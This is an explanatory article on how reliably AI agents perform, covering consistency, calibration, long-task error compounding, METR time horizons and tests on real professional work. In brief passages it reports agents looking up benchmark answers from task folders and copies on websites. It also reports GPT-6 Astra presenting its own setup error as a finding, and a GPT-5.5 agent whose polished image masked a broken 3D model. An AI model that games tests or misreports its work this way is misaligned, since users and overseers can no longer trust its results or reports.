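Calibration improved noticeably. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, is closer to their real success rate. All the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Compliance also improved, with the newest models breaking the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-4o identified the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its judgement may be unreliable.

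Consistency improved little, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computation they used also varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more.

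On GAIA, recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better, and sometimes worse, at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination). On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, though from a low level. For most models there, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random, so an airline could not use their confidence ratings to decide which refunds a person should check.

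The paper's main claim is that overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. This comparison is weaker than the separate findings. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Most models already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy and this average are also measured in different units. The results for consistency and for discrimination on GAIA do not have these problems.

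The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from spring 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The same group has paused adding new models to its main leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*.

### Technical faults and rewording

Agents handled technical faults better than reworded tasks. In the tracker, eight of the 15 agents have a perfect score of 1.00 for robustness to faults. Scores for robustness to rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87.

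Part of the explanation is that the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published procedure, the testing software retried a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About 10% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remained after all three retries, so an agent encountered a fault in about 2% of its calls. Faults are also easy to recognise. A timeout, unlike a misunderstood request, produces an error message, and trying again is usually the right response.

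Some paraphrases also changed the task. In one GAIA-style example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and Paris, which removes two steps. In another example, from a stronger setting that the main results do not use, "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", which an airline agent could take to mean hand luggage. The automatic filter removed paraphrases shorter than ten characters, so it would have caught neither change. The robustness scores therefore reflect some changes in the task as well as in its wording.

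Rewording tasks hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few possible actions, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the program chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

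The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up a very large number of such values. The server processes many users' requests together, and the number it is handling can change how it groups the additions.

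These differences are usually far too small to matter. But if two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single changed word can lead an agent to a different search, a different web page and eventually a different answer.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so their runs also included the usual sampling randomness. Some of the variation came from outside the agent, since the simulated airline customer is a language model and web pages can change between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies ambiguity in the task description as another source. If a request has two reasonable readings, an agent may follow a different one from run to run.

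Engineers could remove the rounding effect by making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. The triage assistant would then always give the same rating for identical notes. But no two nurses write identical notes, and if two ratings were nearly tied, a trivial difference in the notes could still change which one the assistant gives.

### Faulty answer keys

The 24 flawed airline tasks in τ-bench had wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues take this count from a 2025 audit by Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues. A wrong key makes an agent look less accurate and less well calibrated than it is. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly on every run and reports 95% confidence each time, but the key is wrong for two of them. Its measured accuracy is 80%, so it appears overconfident by 15 percentage points. Its outcome consistency is still 1, because it is marked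 wrong on the same two tasks every time.

The researchers found much the same pattern in the full set of tasks and in the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was higher on the sound tasks for all agents, and predictability and safety were higher for nearly all. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, so bad answer keys alone do not explain the low consistency scores.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents could get the GAIA answers in their earlier setup, because the folder with each task's files also contained the correct answer. Some agents also visited websites that had copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answers will score as accurate and consistent, but its score doesn't measure how well it would do on a new question. The researchers removed the answers from the files and blocked common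 sites that host them. They also found that missing software had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, which would have counted as consistent failure.

### Newer models over many runs

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested newer models, running agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts and solved 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, it would have solved only about one task in 50,000 on all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra is therefore much closer to System A, which always solves some tasks and always fails others, than to System B, which may fail on any task.

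Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more like System B. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time, so on about three-quarters of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), agents attempted programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases five times each. The two strongest models came out in a different order depending on the measure:

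| | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |

Opus 5.5 is the better choice for a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best. The choice is harder for a programmer who can use only one attempt, because Opus 5.5 succeeds slightly more often overall but GPT-6 Astra has more tasks on which it never failed.

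The same study shows why a stable benchmark score is poor evidence of consistency. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score, which stayed within about 0.4 points between runs. But it was the least consistent model on individual tasks, where its scores typically varied by 16.9 points. Good and bad results on different tasks cancelled out in the average.

Estimates of consistency can be unstable too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks five times and found that 24 passed at least once but only 12 passed every time. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one agent to 46% for another, a Claude Sonnet model. But in a separate test of 87 tasks, including those 50, the same Sonnet configuration had varying results on only 25%.

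Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in several stages, includes a category of tasks called "B-divert". Eleven of 13 agents got none of these tasks right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of them. The study attributes this to failures that persist when an agent tries again. For such tasks, running the agent several times and taking a vote would not help much.

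### Humanity's First Exam

Agents have to use tools and follow long instructions, so their failures may have many causes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on much simpler problems, without tools. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

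The prompts form 136 families, each with an original "seed" prompt and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. The benchmark therefore tests more than sensitivity to wording, since a picture with different objects is a new question that requires the same skill.

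The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. To pass a family of four prompts, a model had to answer all four correctly on repeated runs. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top model.

Some of this drop occurs because a family offers many chances to fail. If a model had 97% accuracy on every prompt and its errors were independent, it would pass 78% of families when each prompt ran twice and 61% when each ran four times. The actual drop is smaller, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families.

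Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% miscounted objects. Pictures are also common in the test, appearing in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%). A system that reads only text, such as the triage assistant, avoids this kind of error.

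The benchmark can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate seed prompt to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, four times each, and kept the seed only if at least one answer was wrong. The test therefore excludes easy questions that all five models always answered correctly, which may be the great majority. This selection also affects Rojas's statement that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions. That figure is for whole families of prompts over repeated runs, and at least one model had already failed each family's seed.

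Some seeds also pass the filter because of chance errors. If every model had only a 1% chance of getting a certain seed wrong, the 20 attempts would still produce at least one error 18% of the time. The exam better supports the narrower claim that a model can answer a simple question correctly and then fail on the next run or on a close variant. The five best models solved every family when given several tries, so they were capable of answering these questions.

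### Does enough capability make reliability measures redundant?

If models keep improving, separate measures of reliability might become unnecessary, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. The second point is not very convincing, because an airline cares whether its agent handles refunds correctly, and harder benchmarks don't make that task harder.

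For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, as in System B, and highest when each task always succeeds or always fails, as in System A. The table shows the possible range of consistency, assuming runs are independent.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that eight runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 to 1 | 2% to 60% |
| 90% | 0.64 to 1 | 43% to 90% |
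| 99% | 0.96 to 1 | 92% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 to 1 | 99.2% to 99.9% |

Measuring consistency separately adds little when a system is 99.9% accurate. But GPT-6 Astra was roughly 60% accurate on the business tasks, and accuracy at that level is almost no guide to consistency.

The Princeton results give the objection some support. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy correlates with overall reliability at about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Part of this correlation is built in, because the overall score includes how closely an agent's confidence matches its results, and an agent that usually reports high confidence scores well on this measure if it usually succeeds. Accuracy correlates with outcome consistency at only about 0.43.

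The arithmetic also covers only repeated runs of the same tasks. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time on the original wording may do much worse when customers phrase their requests differently. Accuracy also does not measure how much harm the remaining errors do. The objection would hold in practice only if a model were nearly perfect on real requests, as people actually word them, and its rare failures were harmless.

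## Experiments that make the task longer

An agent that processes refunds might finish in ten steps, while one that repairs a large program might need several hundred. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, so an agent that looks dependable on short tasks may often fail on long ones. Researchers study this by lengthening tasks and measuring how quickly the success rate falls.

### How errors add up

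The simplest model assumes that each step has the same probability p of being right, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting t steps right is

success rate = p^t

An agent that is right on 99% of steps completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

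longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Share of steps right (p) | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When an agent gets almost every step right, making a tenth as many errors lets it handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests of single steps can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, for example, looks trivial on such a test.

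For any p in the table's range, a task that an agent completes 99% of the time must be about 69 times shorter than one it completes half the time. For example, an agent with an even chance of finishing a 693-step job has a 99% chance only on jobs of ten steps or fewer.

### A task with nothing left to interpret

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula on a task whose specification fully captures its purpose. They gave the model a list of common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and planning the task required, and a few lines of ordinary code could complete it without error.

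The researchers first told seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

At a constant error rate, a model that was right on 99% of turns would take about 69 turns to fall below 50%. A model that fell that far within 15 turns would have been right on only about 95% of them, which doesn't fit with a nearly perfect start. The error rate must therefore have risen as the task went on.

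Larger models lasted many more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the information they needed. Combining the answers from several runs of a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

### Self-conditioning

The rising error rate had two plausible explanations. Models may get worse as the text they process gets longer, whatever it contains. Or they may be more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

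To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100 by checking only whether the model had added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake in the total did not count against it again.

Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

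A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue the pattern of the preceding text. This is useful when a user supplies good examples to imitate, but when the text is full of wrong sums, the most natural continuation is another wrong sum.

Earlier mistakes had little effect on models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the software removed old reasoning from the history, so each turn was something like a fresh start. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough to stop earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy.

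Thinking also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even the largest models in the 2025 experiment could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with thinking added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which under the simple model means about one error in 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120.

Those scores are now out of date. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a newer test of answers without written reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Difficulty is measured by how long a task takes a person, and GPT-6 Astra has an estimated 50% chance of succeeding at tasks of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is rough because the model gets so many of the tasks right, and anything from 8 minutes to an hour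 is possible. The test also doesn't include manipulated histories, so it doesn't show how far Astra would copy its own mistakes when it answers without written reasoning.

The adding task does not allow recovery, because the researchers counted a run as failed after its first mistake. It also offers none of the choices a real agent faces. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA and a simulated shopping site, so the effect is not limited to addition.

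### Longer versions of realistic tasks

A 2026 experiment on reliability decay used tasks closer to the work people give agents. It tested ten models on 396 tasks across three fields and four length bands, for a total of 23,392 attempts. In software engineering, the score for how gracefully performance declined fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

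No single error rate per step could produce both results. The difference probably has to do with how steps depend on each other. A mistake in one document may not affect the next, but a bad decision at the start of a program can undermine all the code that depends on it.

Some models that did well on short tasks also dropped several places in the ranking on long ones. The strongest models had the highest rate of "meltdowns", up to 19%, because they tried ambitious plans that sometimes got out of control. All ten models did worse on long tasks when given software that stored notes for them.

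*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause of such failures, using more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's repeated presses of the same button don't count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks in databases and operating systems by adding steps that no agent could skip, such as checking permissions. On websites and with the robot, they joined several tasks together.

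They sorted the failures into seven types:

- failing to notice that the surroundings had changed
- misunderstanding the instructions
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- carrying earlier mistakes forward
- running into the limits of memory
- forgetting a constraint that the agent had previously known

A single run could have several of these. In one database example, the agent's commands were each valid, but it ran them in the wrong order. It deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, and the transfer then failed.

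As tasks got longer, poor planning and memory became the main causes of failure. But models also failed in the adding experiment, where they had no planning to do. Agents on real tasks can fail because their plan is bad or because they carry out a good plan badly.

The proportions are uncertain because a language model sorted the failures, and the researchers checked its labels on only 40 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the language model and people was 0.84, higher than the 0.61 among the people themselves. The longer tasks also had more branches and goals, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

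### Why the simple formula often fails

The formula p^t works best as a null model, which predicts the success rate if independent errors were the only cause of failure. A success rate that falls faster than p^t suggests that errors cause more errors, while a slower fall suggests that the agent recovers from mistakes or that the tasks differ in difficulty.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the formula can greatly underestimate success. Suppose an agent is right on 99.9% of steps in half of its tasks and on 95% of steps in the other half. Its average is 97.45%, so the formula predicts success on 8% of 100-step tasks. The true figure is about 46%, because the agent completes 90% of the first group and almost none of the second. If the tasks double in length to 200 steps, success falls only to 41%.

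Real agents show some of this pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. If every task had an even chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

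Within a single task, too, long runs often either stay on course or go badly wrong. The meltdowns in the reliability-decay experiment are an example. If an agent misreads the codebase at step 40, everything it does afterwards is based on that misreading, so its accuracy doesn't return to the usual 99% per step.

Some long tasks may therefore be quite safe for a business to delegate, but it can't identify them from a success rate per step measured on short tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks.

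### Correcting mistakes with and without outside evidence

An agent that corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs half of those errors. Its effective error rate is then 0.5%, and the longest task it can complete half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138.

A check can also do damage, when the agent "corrects" a step that was right. If e is the original error rate, c the share of errors that the agent repairs and f the share of right steps that it spoils, then

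error rate after checking = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

With e at 1% and c at 50%, spoiling just 0.5% of the right steps brings the error rate back to almost 1%. Because nearly all the steps were already right, even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of repairing many errors. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on factual questions had a similar drawback, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones.

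Evidence from outside the model can keep both kinds of mistake rare. A coding agent can run a program and see that it crashes, and a refund agent can check the database and see that no payment has gone out. An agent that only rereads its own reasoning gets no new information, and whatever led it to the wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

Chen and colleagues report that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model has outside evidence. The adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports this. Telling models to verify their own answers did not eliminate self-conditioning, but removing earlier turns, along with the mistakes in them, from the history reduced it.

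Outside checks can also miss errors. A test suite detects only the faults someone wrote a test for. Chen and colleagues note that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, came from weak tests or solutions that had leaked into the training data. In other jobs, such as refunds and triage, the evidence needed for a check may come too late or not at all.

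The scaffolding, or software around a model, determines which checks it can make and what it remembers. According to Chen and colleagues, scaffolding is often the main limit on how long a task an agent can complete, and the same model can complete longer tasks with better scaffolding. But more scaffolding isn't always better, since the ten models did worse with stored notes.

### METR's time horizons

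Counting steps is awkward outside artificial tasks because two agents may divide the same job differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much sooner.

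The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR runs an agent several times on each task and fits this curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. For an 80% success rate, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so

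80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In a note on its methods, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure. Its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. Under the model of independent steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. The actual gap is much wider, partly because some short tasks are hard for AI and some long ones are easy.

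Failures on very short tasks can lengthen an agent's 50% horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026. Its software had applied a mathematical penalty that made all the curves too shallow, and fixing the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

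Even the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with length is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption when analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

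### No 99% horizon, and a limit at 16 hours

For a hospital or an airline, a 99% horizon would be far more useful than a 50% one. METR does not publish one, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Short tasks are hard to design and to time accurately, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

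The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, extending METR's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. The formula for independent steps, starting from the same 12 hours, gives about 10 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and we can't tell from the data which is closer to the true value.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have, since those two have followed similar trends. Even if it does, a horizon that starts at 20 seconds could double several times and still cover very little of anyone's job.

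METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it adopted in January 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and none takes over 30 hours. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its time horizon is beyond them, but there is little data to show how far.

The uncertainty was already large below that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. A few tasks can change such an estimate. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the same model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI research problems.

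In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

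### The dispute over human times

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human times used to calculate it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project. METR acknowledges that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, so the AI's horizon would be shorter if it were measured against that person's times.

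Human completion times also vary widely, and METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For some tasks, including many of the longest, nobody has a successful human time, so a researcher estimates it, usually to within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks rated longest are likely to be overestimates, because some tasks are rated that long partly through error. METR thinks that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

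Failed attempts have the opposite effect. If three people try a task, one finishes in two hours and the other two give up after six, METR records two hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction may or may not be fair, depending on why people failed, because someone who gave up out of boredom provides little evidence about the task's difficulty.

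The same reanalysis found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that stretches all the human times equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the rate of growth. METR may have assigned better people to the harder tasks, which would make the error unequal, but ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

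The trend is therefore better evidence than any individual horizon, but a manager deciding whether to delegate a particular four-hour job needs the individual figure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

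*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is loose because Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The companies' horizons would also be shorter if some of their tasks are impossible for anyone. Even so, the gap is far larger than the 2.3-fold change that ErnestScribbler calculated would result if the human times were consistently wrong by the typical difference between two people.

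## Tests on samples of real professional work

METR chose tasks whose results a program can check, which leaves out much office work. Other researchers take a job that someone was paid to do, give an AI system the same brief and files, and judge the result by the standard that applied to the person. People usually have to do this judging by hand, so these tests are slow and expensive, and many are small.

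### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

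In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work by hand against a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model finished 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. One missed requirement can make the work unacceptable, just as one wrong step can ruin the result of a long task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 95% chance for each, it still meets all ten only about 60% of the time.

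The models also found some requirements much easier to meet than others. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models and gave them too small a token budget (the amount of text they could produce), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup mistake had caused them.

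In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or inferring a pattern from examples.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*. An employer who relied on the index would not have expected the 17-point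 gap between the two models on Epoch's tasks.

Hong also reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This makes self-review a weak safeguard, because a model that overrates its first draft is unlikely to revise it.

In a separate test, Epoch asked models to invent an AI training technique that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye (2026) conclude in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, but will claim that it can.

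In the November results, two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a contractor, though not that of an employee. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore leaves out at least one task AI can usually do.

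OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's graders did not find that outputs on Epoch's tasks met such standards, although Epoch may be stricter than many employers.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs from 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, videos, music and web applications. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

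When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These are the index's latest results, and newer models may well do better. Some of the increase came from better scaffolding. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The researchers added the critic because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output, like the models in Epoch's tests.

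One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

The researchers tried to automate the judging with an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted its strictness until its overall acceptance rate matched that of the human judges on four earlier models. Then they applied it to two models it had never judged before:

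| | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted far too much of the new models' work. Human judges had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the automated judge accepted. The Center for AI Safety explains that judging this work requires skilled use of professional software, which current agents are still bad at.

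Agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, so time horizons do not describe this kind of work well. For example, agents still cannot transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they take only minutes to do some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

### Tests across many professions

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. At about the same time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on only 2.5% of projects.

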